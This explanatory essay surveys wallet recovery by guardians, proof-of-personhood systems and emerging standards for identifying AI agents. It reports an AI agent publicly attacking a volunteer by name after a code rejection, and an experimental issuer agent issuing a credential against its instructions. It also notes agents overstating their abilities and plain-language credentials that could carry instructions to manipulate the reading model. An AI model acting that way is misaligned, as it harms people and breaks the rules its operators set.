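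The proposal for sovereign recovery makes a similar point about trust. Many people know somebody honest enough to guard their savings, but an honest guardian can still lose a phone or fall for a trick. Suppose each guardian has a 10% chance per year of losing their own key or falling out of touch, and the owner never replaces anyone. A three-of-five scheme would still work 99% of the time after one year, but only 67% of the time after five and 23% after ten. The 10% is invented, but any steady rate of loss makes recovery less likely over time, and nothing reminds owners to check on their guardians until they need them.

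The opposite danger is that guardians collude to steal the wallet. The sovereign recovery design tries to prevent this by having the owner choose the replacement key in advance, so that guardians can transfer the wallet only to that key. Dishonest guardians would then need to steal the key as well. But the owner now has a second key to look after, and someone who struggled to keep one safe may lose both. The author suggests backing up the replacement key with several cloud providers, since a thief can't use it without the guardians' help.

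Asking someone to be a guardian also reveals that the owner has something worth protecting. In Magma Collective's survey, people cared more about hiding the guardians' identities than the owner's, presumably because a thief with a list of guardians knows whom to approach. Smart-contract wallets can make this worse by publicly recording guardians and attempted recoveries. Fear of revealing their wealth is a plausible reason for owners to avoid guardians, but nobody seems to have measured how many avoid them for this reason.

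Three of Magma Collective's respondents worried that they would forget which guardians they had chosen. A reminder for the owner could also help a thief, as in Microsoft's trial of trusted contacts.

### Apollo: hiding the guardians from everyone

Mishra, Colombo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo*, try to escape this dilemma by giving something to everybody in the owner's address book. Trusted people receive real pieces of the key. Everyone else receives random numbers, which the researchers call chaff, and nobody can tell the two apart. The process has four steps:

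1. The phone suggests whom to trust, based on calls and messages, and the owner edits the list.
2. It sends real pieces or chaff to every contact's phone in the background.
3. After losing the phone, the owner buys another and gradually gets back in touch with people. Each contact's phone passes on whatever it holds.
4. The new phone tries combinations of pieces until one restores the key.

The owner doesn't need to remember who the guardians are, or even that the wallet exists. Friends never learn whether they were chosen, so nobody takes offence at being left out, and the owner can remove someone without an awkward conversation. The owner also doesn't have to ask anyone for a favour during setup.

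Trying combinations of pieces is the slow step. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten pieces from 30, and the phone is not given the number ten. Mishra and colleagues shorten the search by first dividing the key into several parts, all of which the owner needs, and then using Shamir's method to split each part with a threshold of only three. The phone can then search for one part at a time, in groups of three pieces. After 30 reconnections, their prototype checked everything in 0.12 seconds, compared with more than 25 hours for the simple version. The drawback is that an owner may need slightly more guardians than the chosen threshold, because the first ten may happen to hold too few pieces of one part.

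Forgetting who the guardians are still slows recovery. Suppose an owner has 150 contacts, 20 of whom are guardians, and ten guardians must respond. An owner who remembers all the guardians needs to reach about ten people, one who remembers 40% of them needs to reach about 30, and one who remembers none needs to reach about 71. Somebody rebuilding their life after a disaster might take months to reach that many people.

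The researchers tested security by simulating attackers. Their strongest realistic attacker knew 30% of the guardians, got a piece of the key from half of the contacts it approached, and had a 5% chance of being reported by each one. It succeeded less than 0.1% of the time, but 30% of the time when there was no risk of being reported. Most of the protection therefore depends on the 5% reporting rate, which the researchers set at half the rate found in a study of phishing emails. The result is plausible at that rate, since an attacker who approaches 100 people has only a 0.6% chance of not being reported. But the true rate could be much lower if the attacker uses a cloned voice.

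No users have tried Apollo, and its assumption that people remember 40% of their guardians comes from classic experiments on memorising syllables. The design works best if Apple or Google builds it into every phone. As a separate app, it would need all the owner's contacts to install it, and having the app would suggest that its user had something to hide.

### What wallet owners use instead

Guardians have to compete with methods that involve no friends at all.

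| Method | Who restores access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written list of words | the owner | anyone who finds it can take the money |
| Friends as guardians | several friends | friends may be slow, careless or dishonest |
| Own devices as guardians | the owner | one fire or burglary may take them all |
| Backup split among companies | companies that check identity | an impostor may pass the check |
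| Passkey with cloud backup | the backup provider | losing that account may mean losing the wallet |
| Company custody | the company | hackers or a government may reach the money |

Owners have the least to do when a company keeps their key, as exchanges such as Coinbase and Binance do. A customer who loses a phone proves their identity and logs in again. Mangipudi, Desai and colleagues put thefts from exchanges since 2012 at about $2.6 billion, but the popularity of exchanges suggests that many people would rather accept that risk than look after a key.

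Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, sells a service called Recover that splits a backup into encrypted fragments, stores them with several companies and releases them after an identity check. The owner gets the benefit of a threshold without having to contact guardians. When Safe, a leading provider of smart-contract wallets, introduced its own recovery service, its partners were also institutions, a digital-asset bank and a company that specialises in recovering cryptocurrency. Safe's contract lets a designated recoverer propose new owners, and the current owners can cancel the change during a delay. This preserves the mechanism Buterin championed, even when an institution does the vouching.

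Newer wallets increasingly use passkeys or an email login instead of guardians. Dune describes passkeys as becoming a standard feature, and in June 2025 the company behind MetaMask, one of the most popular wallets, bought a firm whose software lets people recover a wallet through familiar logins. Another approach rebuilds the key from several ordinary login factors. In a trial, 27 people completed tasks 71% faster with it than with a conventional wallet.

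With a passkey, an owner who loses every device may still need to recover an Apple or Google account, possibly by calling a trusted contact.

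## Vouching that an account belongs to a real and unique person

A guardian or trusted contact only has to recognise a friend, but a website that holds a vote among strangers has to verify that a person is behind each account and that nobody votes from more than one.

AI has made it harder to establish that an account belongs to a real and unique person. Websites used to rely on CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people could solve but programs could not. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge of one common type in no more attempts than a person needs. It also cites an experiment in which judges talked to a person and a language model and took the model for the human 73% of the time. Biometric Update's *Proof of personhood protocols jockey to establish networks of 'verified humans'* describes researchers whose bots posed as people and posted over 1,700 comments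 on a Reddit debating forum. Reddit then began looking for outside help with checking its users.

In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta separates two problems that such software causes. First, one person can run a thousand convincing accounts, which ruins any petition, review site or vote that assumes one account per person. Second, nobody can tell whose agent is acting. Her example is an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. After a volunteer at a charting project rejected its code, the agent published a post attacking him by name, and its operator was hard to trace.

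An account can belong to a real person without being that person's only account. Maria, for example, may have one account that her colleagues vouch for and another that her relatives vouch for. Even if everyone who vouches is honest, she can vote twice. The people who know her can confirm that she exists, but they cannot know that she has no other account, so a system for counting people needs some other way to check for duplicates.

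### Proof of Humanity

Proof of Humanity is a public list of people on the Ethereum network. Kleros, an online arbitration service, and the Democracy Earth Foundation, a non-profit, launched it in 2021. Kleros' *Proof of Humanity FAQ* and Kleros' *Proof of Humanity 2.0 Tutorial* set out the current procedure:

1. The applicant submits a name, a photo and a video. In the video they show their wallet address on a sign and state that they are human and not already on the list.
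2. They pay a deposit, which they get back if they are accepted.
3. Somebody already on the list vouches for them.
4. For three and a half days, anyone may challenge the application. Kleros's jurors settle the dispute, and an applicant who loses forfeits the deposit.
5. An applicant who survives this stage joins the list for a year and then has to reapply.

The person vouching confirms that the applicant exists, and the public video lets everybody else look for duplicates. That search gets harder as the list grows. A list of 17,000 people contains about 144 million pairs of faces, so members need software to find likely matches. Kate Sills, a software engineer interviewed in Time's *How Blockchain Could Solve the Problem of Digital Identity*, thought people could register repeatedly by changing their make-up or facial hair.

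Members get no reward for vouching, which Kleros calls "a benevolent act". If the jurors find that an applicant is a duplicate or has stolen somebody's identity, everyone who vouched for that applicant loses their own membership. Each member can vouch for only one applicant at a time, but can vouch again once that applicant is accepted. Membership could therefore double every three and a half days if everyone kept vouching, so the limit would do little to slow an organised group.

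Enrolment started quickly. The Defiant's *Identity is the one vulnerability* reports that 5,000 people enrolled in the first two months. Santiago Siri, a board member, told Time in January 2022 that the project had 14,000 users after 11 months, and *Proof of Humanity* (Cossar, Merk and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at over 17,000 within two years. Registrations expire, so the number of current members at any time was probably lower.

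Money explains much of the early growth. Everyone on the list received regular payments in a cryptocurrency called UBI, worth $50 to $100 a month in early 2022. The deposit was then about $400, but applicants expected to get it back. The token soon lost most of its value, and Ethereum's fees sometimes exceeded a month's payments. Growth slowed over the same period, though members were also quarrelling about how to run the project.

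Few services gave people another reason to join. According to MEDLab's *Proof of Humanity DAO* (2026), the project had no established use beyond handing out UBI when it put its members in charge. By mid-2023, a supporter planning its next version wanted to delay the launch until there were strong apps, because people otherwise had little reason to register (*The way forward for Proof Of Humanity (Origin)*). A preview of the project's website, *The Internet of Humans*, lists Gitcoin, Lens and other services as part of its "ecosystem", but this does not show that they depend on its list of verified people. One team that considered using Proof of Humanity objected that it is hard to persuade people to pay to claim an account (*What we think about Proof of Humanity*). The team also disliked the public link between a person's face and their wallet, which exposes their finances.

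The same supporter worried about people who got others to register and then kept the keys to the new accounts. Each video showed a real and unique person, so neither the voucher nor the challengers would have seen anything wrong. The supporter proposed that applicants also declare on camera that they controlled the wallet, but admitted that some might still take money to lie.

A critic on the project's forum describes a different abuse in *On PoHs ugly judicial underbelly and a way forward*. Nobody could challenge an application until a member had vouched for the applicant. A member who spotted a small mistake in a stranger's application, such as a wrong letter in the wallet address, could therefore vouch for the stranger, challenge the application and win the deposit. The penalty for bad vouching did not apply, because it covered only duplicates and stolen identities. The critic also mentions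 volunteers in Telegram groups who vouched for applicants, although members were supposed to vouch only for people they had met.

By the critic's count, honest applicants lost about 80 ether through mistakes, or roughly 500 deposits at the early 2022 rate. The critic was arguing against Kleros during a bitter dispute, so the total may be unreliable, but the rules do create the incentive described.

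That dispute split the project in November 2022, and MEDLab found in April 2026 that only the version Kleros supports still seemed active. Kleros (2026) has connected it to Circles, another basic-income currency, and admits people on the original list to the trial of its new court, so Kleros itself is one of the main relying parties. In January, five years after the launch, Kleros (2026) again began paying people to enrol, offering free tokens to the first 10,000 to register. The Proof of Humanity forum was quiet through most of 2024 and 2025, but people posted in six threads over three days in November 2026, including one about using graph analysis to catch false accounts.

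### BrightID and the graph argument

BrightID already uses vouching to check that an account belongs to a real and unique person. Users record connections with people they know, and software examines the resulting network for groups of accounts that look fake. Users don't have to provide a video, deposit or identity document. A service can then check whether BrightID has classified a user as unique, without learning the user's name.

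The argument for this design is that false accounts are easy to create but links to honest people are hard to get. An attacker can make a million accounts and connect them to each other in an afternoon, but to connect one of them to the rest of the network, the attacker has to persuade a real person to accept it.

A small example shows how software can use this. Six friends are all linked to one another, and an attacker has made six false accounts that are also all linked to one another. The two groups look identical, so the software starts from the account of one friend, Ana, who is known to be real. It follows three random links in a row and records where it ends up. After many of these walks, it accepts any account where at least 4% of them ended.

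| Links between friends and false accounts | False accounts | Walks ending at a false account | False accounts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, through Ana's friend Ben | 6 | 5% | none |
| One, through Ben | 600 | 6% | none |
| Six, one through each friend | 6 | 35% | all six |

The attacker gains almost nothing by making a hundred times as many accounts, because every walk still has to pass through Ben. But if each friend accepts one link, out of carelessness or for $5, the attacker gets all six accounts accepted for at most $30. The software cannot distinguish a sold link from a real friendship.

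The same rule can reject honest people. If Gus is new in town and knows only Ben, about 2.7% of the walks end at his account, the same share that end at the false account linked to Ben. DiResta raises this objection to BrightID. She thinks it may suit bounded communities but could shut out newcomers, dissidents and isolated people. She also considers social graphs the most private of the methods she surveys.

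Maria's two accounts would pass easily, since both have plenty of links to real people. A graph of these links is good evidence that an account is not part of a crowd of fakes, but much weaker evidence that its owner has only one account.

Real systems use bigger networks and better methods than this example. Porobov (2026) writes in *The Price of Forgery* that SybilLimit, SumUp and other early designs came with proven limits on how many false accounts a social graph can absorb. He notes that academics tested such designs on artificial networks against simulated attackers. The proofs cannot guarantee that people will be careful about whom they link to, and Facebook's trouble with fake friends suggests that some people are not.

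Porobov writes that BrightID has been live for years and considers it proof that a web of trust can work without biometrics or a central operator. *Proof-of-Social-Capital* (2025) is more guarded, because the guarantee's strength depends on how honest the graph's connections are and how well the software detects clusters. As with Facebook's Trusted Contacts, the length of time BrightID has run does not show how many people use it.

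### World's iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, uses iris scans instead of vouching by friends. A device called an orb photographs a person's iris and turns the image into a code. If the code does not match anyone already enrolled, the person receives a credential called a World ID. They can later prove to a website that they hold one without saying who they are. Each proof includes a number that stays the same whenever that person uses that website, so the site can spot a second account, but other sites see different numbers.

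World says it has verified about 18 million people, roughly a thousand times the total that Cossar and colleagues give for Proof of Humanity. Cryptonewz's *Worldcoin Sets New Sign-Up Record in Argentina Despite Ongoing Investigation* repeats an earlier claim of 2.2 million sign-ups. Both figures measure enrolment, not how much anyone uses or relies on the verification.

World's success at enrolling people is some evidence that people sign up more readily when they don't have to ask anyone for a favour. But World also gave people tokens and had far more money behind it than Proof of Humanity did. DiResta reports concerns about whether people in developing countries understood the risks when they accepted the tokens.

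Enrolment figures in this field can also overstate how many people have been verified. Humanity Protocol, a rival of World that is unrelated to Proof of Humanity, had issued nine million IDs when its founder admitted that it had verified only about one million of the holders as human. DL News' *Humanity Protocol token plummets* reports that up to 88% of the network could be bots.

Regulators object mainly to how World handles the scans. Kenya's government suspended World's operations over data privacy after hundreds of thousands of people had signed up, and Argentina's data protection agency opened an inquiry into how World collects, stores and uses personal data. DiResta mentions halts and suspensions in several other places. A mistake in storing the scans could have lasting effects because people can't replace an iris the way they can replace a leaked password.

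Siri raises a different objection, that outsiders cannot easily check whether the owner of an iris database has filled it with invented eyes, whereas anyone can inspect the faces on Proof of Humanity's list. Proof of Humanity gives up its members' privacy to allow that inspection. World gives its users more privacy from websites, but the public has to trust World's count.

### Credentials from many issuers

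In *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), DiResta and a large group from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations proposed a more general approach. There would be many issuers, each giving every eligible person at most one credential. An issuer could be a government or a private body and would not have to use biometrics. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Balancing online trustworthiness and anonymity with personhood credentials* stresses that, by default, issuers and websites should be unable to trace a person's activity even if they pool their records.

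When a site accepts many issuers, no single company or state decides who counts as a person, but one person may be able to pose as several visitors. Porcelli shows that the number of visitors one person can pose as is at most the sum of what each accepted issuer allows. If a site accepts four issuers and each allows one identity per person, Maria can have four accounts. A site that accepts only one issuer gets an exact count but excludes everyone who cannot or will not deal with that issuer.

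His own proposal starts from the digital identity wallets that European Union countries must offer residents by the end of December 2026. A person shows the wallet to an issuer once per period and receives a batch of anonymous tokens. Their browser spends one at each site they visit. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it cannot recognise a token later, even with the site's help. Nobody has to recruit or scan users, because governments have already established who their residents are.

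The wallets currently let a user appear to an issuer under several pseudonyms, so a determined person could collect several batches. Porcelli acknowledges that the limit will not apply per person until wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym per issuer.

Public demand for such credentials may also be weakest on social media, where bots are most visible. In a survey that DiResta conducted with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, more than three-quarters of respondents were willing to prove their personhood this way to a medical or financial service. Only about a quarter would do the same on social media.

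*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining personhood credentials from trusted authorities with relationship credentials from acquaintances, like those in the First Person Network. The personhood credentials can also confirm facts such as age. The holder can use both kinds in one proof without revealing the credentials themselves.

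This division of labour seems sensible. An authority that enrols everyone can check for duplicates, which Maria's friends cannot do, but a passport office does not know whether she is reliable, as her colleagues do. Because the framework is mathematical, it defines what a secure system must do and gives efficient ways to build one, but it cannot show whether people would bother to issue relationship credentials.

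### Lending a credential to an agent

All these systems check a person at enrolment and then trust whoever holds the key. Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in August 2019, also required its members to prove repeatedly that they were real and unique people. They all solved puzzles at the same time, so that nobody could take the test for two accounts. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, found that hidden pools of accounts soon formed anyway. Most were run by "puppeteers", who in the best cases paid people to pass the test and hand over their keys. The problem had become a crisis by May 2022, even though the network was verifying humans.

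AI agents make this kind of lending much more useful, and often innocent. Someone might lend an agent their credential to read websites for them, or rent the credential to a stranger whose agent posts advertisements. Porcelli concedes that a site using his tokens could not tell these cases apart, and he deliberately allows people to lend tokens to their own software.

If someone lends an AI agent a personhood credential of the kind Adler and colleagues propose, the credential still proves that an issuer accepted some person. If the issuer did its job, it also limits how many accounts that person's credential can support. It does not prove that the person is present, wrote the comment or knows what the agent is doing. A relationship credential under Choudhuri and colleagues' framework also shows that somebody had dealings with the holder, but an agent that borrows it benefits from a reputation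 it did not earn. Showing that the agent had permission to act calls for a separate record of delegation.

The limit on accounts is still useful because it makes extra votes more expensive. If renting a credential cost a hypothetical $20, 1,000 extra votes would cost $20,000, whereas 1,000 email accounts might cost almost nothing. Porobov points out that nobody publishes the real price for any of these systems. He proposes to find it by offering members a slowly rising payment to declare their accounts false and give them up. The payment at which many account holders suddenly accept would show what it costs to obtain an account, whether by forging it or by renting it from a real person.

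## Proving which AI agent is acting

A personhood credential lent to an agent shows at most that a real person was involved. A business about to pay an agent also needs to know whose agent it is. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose payment agent is told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. Before paying, the company needs to know whether the invoicing agent belongs to the supplier or is a convincing fake set up by a thief.

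### What "which agent" can mean

The company in this example mainly wants to identify the operator, the business that runs the agent. An auditor may care more about the model or about how the operator has configured it. An engineer tracing a fault may need to find which of thousands of running copies sent a particular message.

| Meaning | Possible evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | a certificate for the operator's domain name | which software the operator is running |
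| Model | a fingerprint computed from the trained model | the instructions and tools around it |
| Configuration | a fingerprint of the instructions and tools | what the agent reads while it works |
| Running copy | a short-lived certificate for one process | what that process does next |

People seldom need such distinctions, because a person has one body for life. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, an operator can change every part of an agent, and the agent has no legal standing of its own. Anyone it cheats has to look for the person or organisation behind it.

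Copying an agent makes it even harder to prove which one is acting. Suppose an employee of the supplier copies the invoicing agent, including its private key, from a company server to a laptop. Both copies can now produce valid signatures, and the payer cannot tell which one sent the invoice. A company can reduce this risk on its own machines by giving each running process a separate key that soon expires. Software has to issue these keys automatically, because companies have 144 non-human identities for every human one, according to one analysis that Otsuka and colleagues cite. To stop copying altogether, the company would have to tie the key to a physical device.

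### The precedent of website certificates

Most proposals start with the operator, and several borrow from the system that identifies websites. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that the site's certificate leads back to an authority on the browser's built-in list. The authority has usually checked only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a particular code on the site.

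Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that opened to the public in late 2015, made certificates free and automated the check. By its figures, the share of web pages that browsers loaded over encrypted connections rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. By then Let's Encrypt was serving about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff. Browser makers also pressed sites to encrypt, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the rise.

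Visitors rely on these certificates without judging anyone themselves. PGP relied on its users to rate each signer, whereas a handful of browser makers vet the authorities for everyone. But this means a single bad authority can endanger almost everyone. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, and somebody used one for Google's domains to spy on people, mostly in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks.

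Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would stop accepting Symantec's certificates, after finding that the company had issued certificates improperly. Symantec was too big to drop at once, so Google phased in the change over more than a year to let websites replace their certificates. Since 2018 Chrome has also required authorities to enter new certificates in public logs, where a domain's owner can look for false ones.

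A fraudster can hold a valid certificate. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, reported that 84% of phishing sites used encryption by the end of 2020. In Courtney and colleagues' example, the thief registers a domain that resembles the supplier's and gets a genuine certificate for it. Stricter certificates name the organisation, but operators rarely use them for agents.

### Agent Name Service

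Agent Name Service (ANS) extends the website system to agents. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, contributed to the standard. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to adopt ANS, and made it an official project on 10 November 2026. The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the specifications as drafts under active development. Under the April draft, the supplier would register its invoicing agent like this:

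1. The supplier sends a registration authority the agent's domain name, version number and contact address, with a request for a certificate.
2. The authority checks that the supplier controls the domain, using the same automated method as Let's Encrypt.
3. The supplier gets two certificates. One is an ordinary website certificate for the domain. The other comes from a private authority and covers a name that combines the domain with the version number.
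4. The registration authority enters the registration in a public log that it can add to but cannot quietly alter.
5. The supplier adds entries to its domain records that point to the log.

The payer decides how much to check:

| Level | What the payer's software checks |
|---|---|
| Bronze | the ordinary website certificate |
| Silver | the certificate, and that its fingerprint matches the supplier's domain records |
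| Gold | all of the above, and that the log contains the registration |

Bronze requires only what an ordinary website already offers, so a company could truthfully say it checks agents to an ANS standard without ever consulting an ANS record.

Even Gold does not stop the thief in the $50,000 example. The thief controls the look-alike domain, so they can register an agent there, get both certificates and appear in the log. The payer is safe only if it already knows the supplier's real domain or checks something that ties the domain to the company, such as the company's number in an international register of legal entities. ANS accepts such numbers but does not require them. The log helps afterwards, because the thief cannot erase the registration.

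The version number has a similar weakness. Operators must register a new version whenever they change the software, but the log records only the version they declare. Monitoring services compare the agent's domain records and published description with the log. They don't check the running code, which Courtney and colleagues leave to future work. An operator who swaps the model without registering a new version would still pass at Gold.

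Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that businesses can use ANS to verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. The April draft describes no way to do that. Sine also imagines a supplier that buys a purchasing agent and nudges it to recommend the supplier's products, while keeping the same software and domain. ANS would revoke the old registration if it detected that control of the domain had changed. But if the supplier bought the company that owned the domain, the registered owner might stay the same.

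Honest operators may also find the rule a burden. The ANS software reduces a new registration to one command, but the draft's target for an authority is only 1,000 registrations an hour. If ten million agents each changed once a week, they would need about 60,000 registrations an hour, or 60 authorities working at the target rate.

The later specifications may require less. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a machine-written news report, describes the version certificate as optional. According to the report, a payer who checks offline could take up to 2 hours and 10 minutes to learn that ANS has revoked an agent. A thief could collect many payments in that time.

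GoDaddy currently runs a registry of agents, hosts the public log and issues website certificates for agents whose operators do not bring their own, according to its *Discover Verified AI Agents*. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if one organisation runs both the registration authority and the log, an intruder there could forge entries with no independent check. They propose publishing the log's state on an outside ledger and letting several organisations compete. Even then, ANS would have no equivalent of the browser makers, who punished bad authorities and made certificates nearly compulsory.

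### Signed requests from crawlers

Web Bot Auth comes closer to having such an enforcer. It lets websites recognise crawlers, which fetch pages in bulk for search engines and AI companies, and agents that browse for a user. These programs normally identify themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes a public key on its own domain and signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers the site's name and an expiry time, so someone who intercepts a request cannot reuse it on another site or after it expires.

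Companies such as Cloudflare and Amazon filter traffic for many websites, so they can check signatures without website owners having to build anything. OpenAI signs the requests from its ChatGPT agent. Operators have a reason to sign because websites often block bots they do not recognise, just as website owners had a reason to get certificates once Chrome began warning visitors about sites without them. But the signature identifies only whoever holds the operator's key. Thousands of copies of an agent can share that key, and a website cannot tell from the signature what any of them will do.

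### A registry of agents and a registry of chips

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) gives agents identifiers and signed credentials instead of relying on the operator's own domain. Vouched, an identity-checking company, donated the specification to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, in March 2026. cheqd, a company working with Vouched, reports that about 27,000 agents and MCP servers are in Vouched's registry. (MCP servers are programs that connect agents to tools and data.)

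Existing servers will have to go through a "claim flow" before they move fully to a new kind of identifier. This suggests that Vouched may have listed some of them before their operators confirmed anything. If so, the 27,000 figure includes servers that Vouched found itself and that their operators had not enrolled. All the current identifiers are also under one domain that Vouched controls, so anyone who took over that domain could replace the keys.

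The registry also gives agents reputation scores, but nobody signs them. cheqd proposes publishing signed scores that outsiders can recalculate from the same inputs. Recalculating a score would expose tampering, but the score would still be unreliable if the inputs were misleading.

There is little evidence that KYA-OS is being used. Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* mentions demonstrations in which agents bought goods for consumers. The lowest of the protocol's three compliance levels requires only identifiers that existing login systems provide. A press release, 01net.it's *Vouched and the Decentralized Identity Foundation Launch KYA-OS*, reports nearly 10,000 visitors to the protocol's resources in four months, but visits measure interest more than adoption.

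*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes addressing the copying problem with the security chips in many computers and phones, each of which holds a private key that software cannot copy out. A registrar would check the manufacturer's certificate for the chip and issue one permanent identity. A shared registry would limit each chip to one identity, so someone who wanted 1,000 false identities would need 1,000 devices. Agents without a chip could still join, but at a lower level of trust.

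The scheme limits the number of identities more than the number of agents, since one server could run thousands of agents behind a single identity. Malicious software on that server could also use the chip to sign on its behalf. By design, Drake identifies the machine and leaves checks on its software to other tools.

The shared registry does not exist yet because nobody has set up the body that would govern it. For now, each issuer keeps its own registry, and a dishonest issuer could give the same device many identities. Drake expects the governing body to catch this by comparing issuers' records.

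### Supporters, registrations and checks

Announcing support for a standard takes little effort, and registering an agent takes only slightly more. Neither protects anyone until a relying party checks the registration and refuses agents that fail the check.

| System | Public supporters | Registered | Relying parties that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | all major browsers | hundreds of millions of sites | browsers, on every encrypted visit |
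| ANS | 11 organisations | total unclear | some directory software can; use unclear |
| Web Bot Auth | Cloudflare, Amazon, OpenAI and others | total unclear | some companies that filter web traffic |
| KYA-OS | Vouched, cheqd and a working group | about 27,000 entries | demonstrations; wider use unclear |
| Drake's registry | the company behind it | 20 or so test identities | two services of the same company |

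The Linux Foundation presents two integrations as early adoption of ANS. One agent directory supports verification of ANS identities, and a search tool called ANS Finder passes the tests for a related standard. Both show that software can work with ANS, but not how often anyone uses ANS to check an agent before trusting it.

GoDaddy's log is public, so an outsider could probably count the registrations. But the count would exaggerate the number of agents, because every new version creates another entry. An operator who updates one agent weekly would add about 52 entries a year.

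### Public reputation records

ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum network, is closer to peer vouching. Anyone can register an agent in a public record on the blockchain. The agent's clients, which may be other agents, can leave feedback, and validators can record the results of checks on its work. A newcomer can read that history without relying on a company's private database.

Registration alone gives little assurance about an agent. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* lets operators omit the field that lists which kinds of trust evidence an agent supports, in which case the record only helps others find the agent. *Know Your Agent*, a page from RNWY, a company that sells agent identities, reports more than 30,000 registrations in the first week. It is unclear how many of these belong to working agents.

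Quicknode's *Agent #24661* shows an agent registered in March 2026. The description covers what an AI agent is in general, but not what this one does. Eight months later, the agent had no feedback and no validations. It would still count as one registration in any total, though a single example cannot show how common such records are.

Even a record full of praise may be unreliable. An operator can create 20 blockchain addresses and have each one leave good feedback for the operator's own agent, which is called a Sybil attack. Requiring a payment before each review would not help much, because the operator would be paying itself and would lose only the network fees.

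Quicknode's own score gives feedback a weight of 59%, a component labelled "sybil" 24% and reliability 18%. An agent with perfect feedback could apparently get more than half the maximum score with zero on the other two. A useful audit would test whether each agent responds, then check whether its reviewers' money came from its operator.

### Agents that check each other's credentials

Agents can also exchange evidence directly. An agent or its owner can create a decentralized identifier without asking a central registrar. The identifier points to a public document, often on a blockchain, that lists the agent's public keys. Anybody can create as many of these identifiers as they like, so one alone shows only that the same key holder has come back. To show more, the agent presents verifiable credentials, which are signed statements from other parties about who runs it or what it can do.

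*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a small system built to test this. Two organisations each ran two agents. A new agent received a basic credential when its organisation deployed it. It showed this credential to the organisation's issuing agent and received a fuller one. The new agent and an agent from the other organisation then checked each other's credentials. Ordinary software did the cryptography, but a language model decided what to do at every step, following written instructions.

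The researchers ran the steps inside each organisation 100 times per model, and the meeting between organisations ten times per model. They used OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long outperformed. GPT-4.1 completed nearly every run in one organisation but had a low success rate in the other, although the instructions were largely the same. The organisations used different software frameworks, so the models accessed the cryptographic tools in different ways.

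Some agents forgot data they had already received. Others waited indefinitely after a successful check. In several runs the model left out or misspelled part of a credential while passing it along, which invalidated the signature. These failures were mostly safe, because they kept out genuine agents rather than admitting false ones.

In one more serious failure, an agent did not prove its identity, and both agents agreed that a check in one direction was enough. The issuer then went ahead with issuing the credential, against its instructions. This happened only once in more than 800 runs, but no attacker was trying to cause it. A real attacker could repeat the conversation thousands of times and argue for the exception.

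Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that their results depend on their setup. They plan to let ordinary code pass credentials between agents, while the model decides when to start a conversation, what to disclose and how to interpret the claims. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to have any language model copy out a signed file. Ordinary code would also be faster, since cryptography and blockchain lookups took less than 1% of total time.

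The researchers kept the model involved because credentials can contain claims in plain language. One agent could write another a reference without organisations first having to agree on a fixed format. But a dishonest reference could contain instructions to manipulate the model reading it. The design also does not specify how a relying party should decide which issuers to believe. The researchers suggest adapting the European Union's lists of approved issuers, which would bring institutions back into a system meant to let agents control their own identities.

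*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. An agent with a valid identity can exaggerate its abilities in its public profile so that other agents send it most of the work. The paper proposes questioning an agent, when it is contacted, about its current workload or the context it is working from. In trials on an Ethereum test network, responses came within seconds and network fees stayed below a dollar. The security argument assumes that credential issuers behave correctly, so it does not settle which issuers deserve trust.

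### Knowing who an agent is and whether it is reliable

An honest supplier's agent can still pay the wrong invoice or misread a contract. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) argues that identity checks show who is acting but not whether to trust them. The designers of these systems largely agree. Drake likens the hardware registry to a birth certificate office, and Courtney and colleagues leave audits and records of past behaviour to other organisations.

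*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* would require a claim of reliability to cover one particular deployment and specify how independently the agent acts, where it operates, what it may do and which controls contain it. An agent that can only read data in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live accounts, even if both carry the same company's certificate.

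Evidence for such a claim can come from the institution's own records, tests in its own environment, or an independent assessor who repeats the tests. A failed safety test blocks the claim even if the agent performs well on average. A new model, extra tools or wider access can also invalidate the claim.

Identity systems tend to do the opposite and try to preserve an agent's name through such changes. Under ANS, a service that rates agents can attach their reputation to the domain, so each new version inherits the record of the old one. Suppose the supplier's invoicing agent has handled two years of payments without an error, and the supplier then replaces the agent's model. The agent keeps its domain and reputation, even though nobody has tested how the new model handles an invoice.

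## Proving who authorised an AI agent

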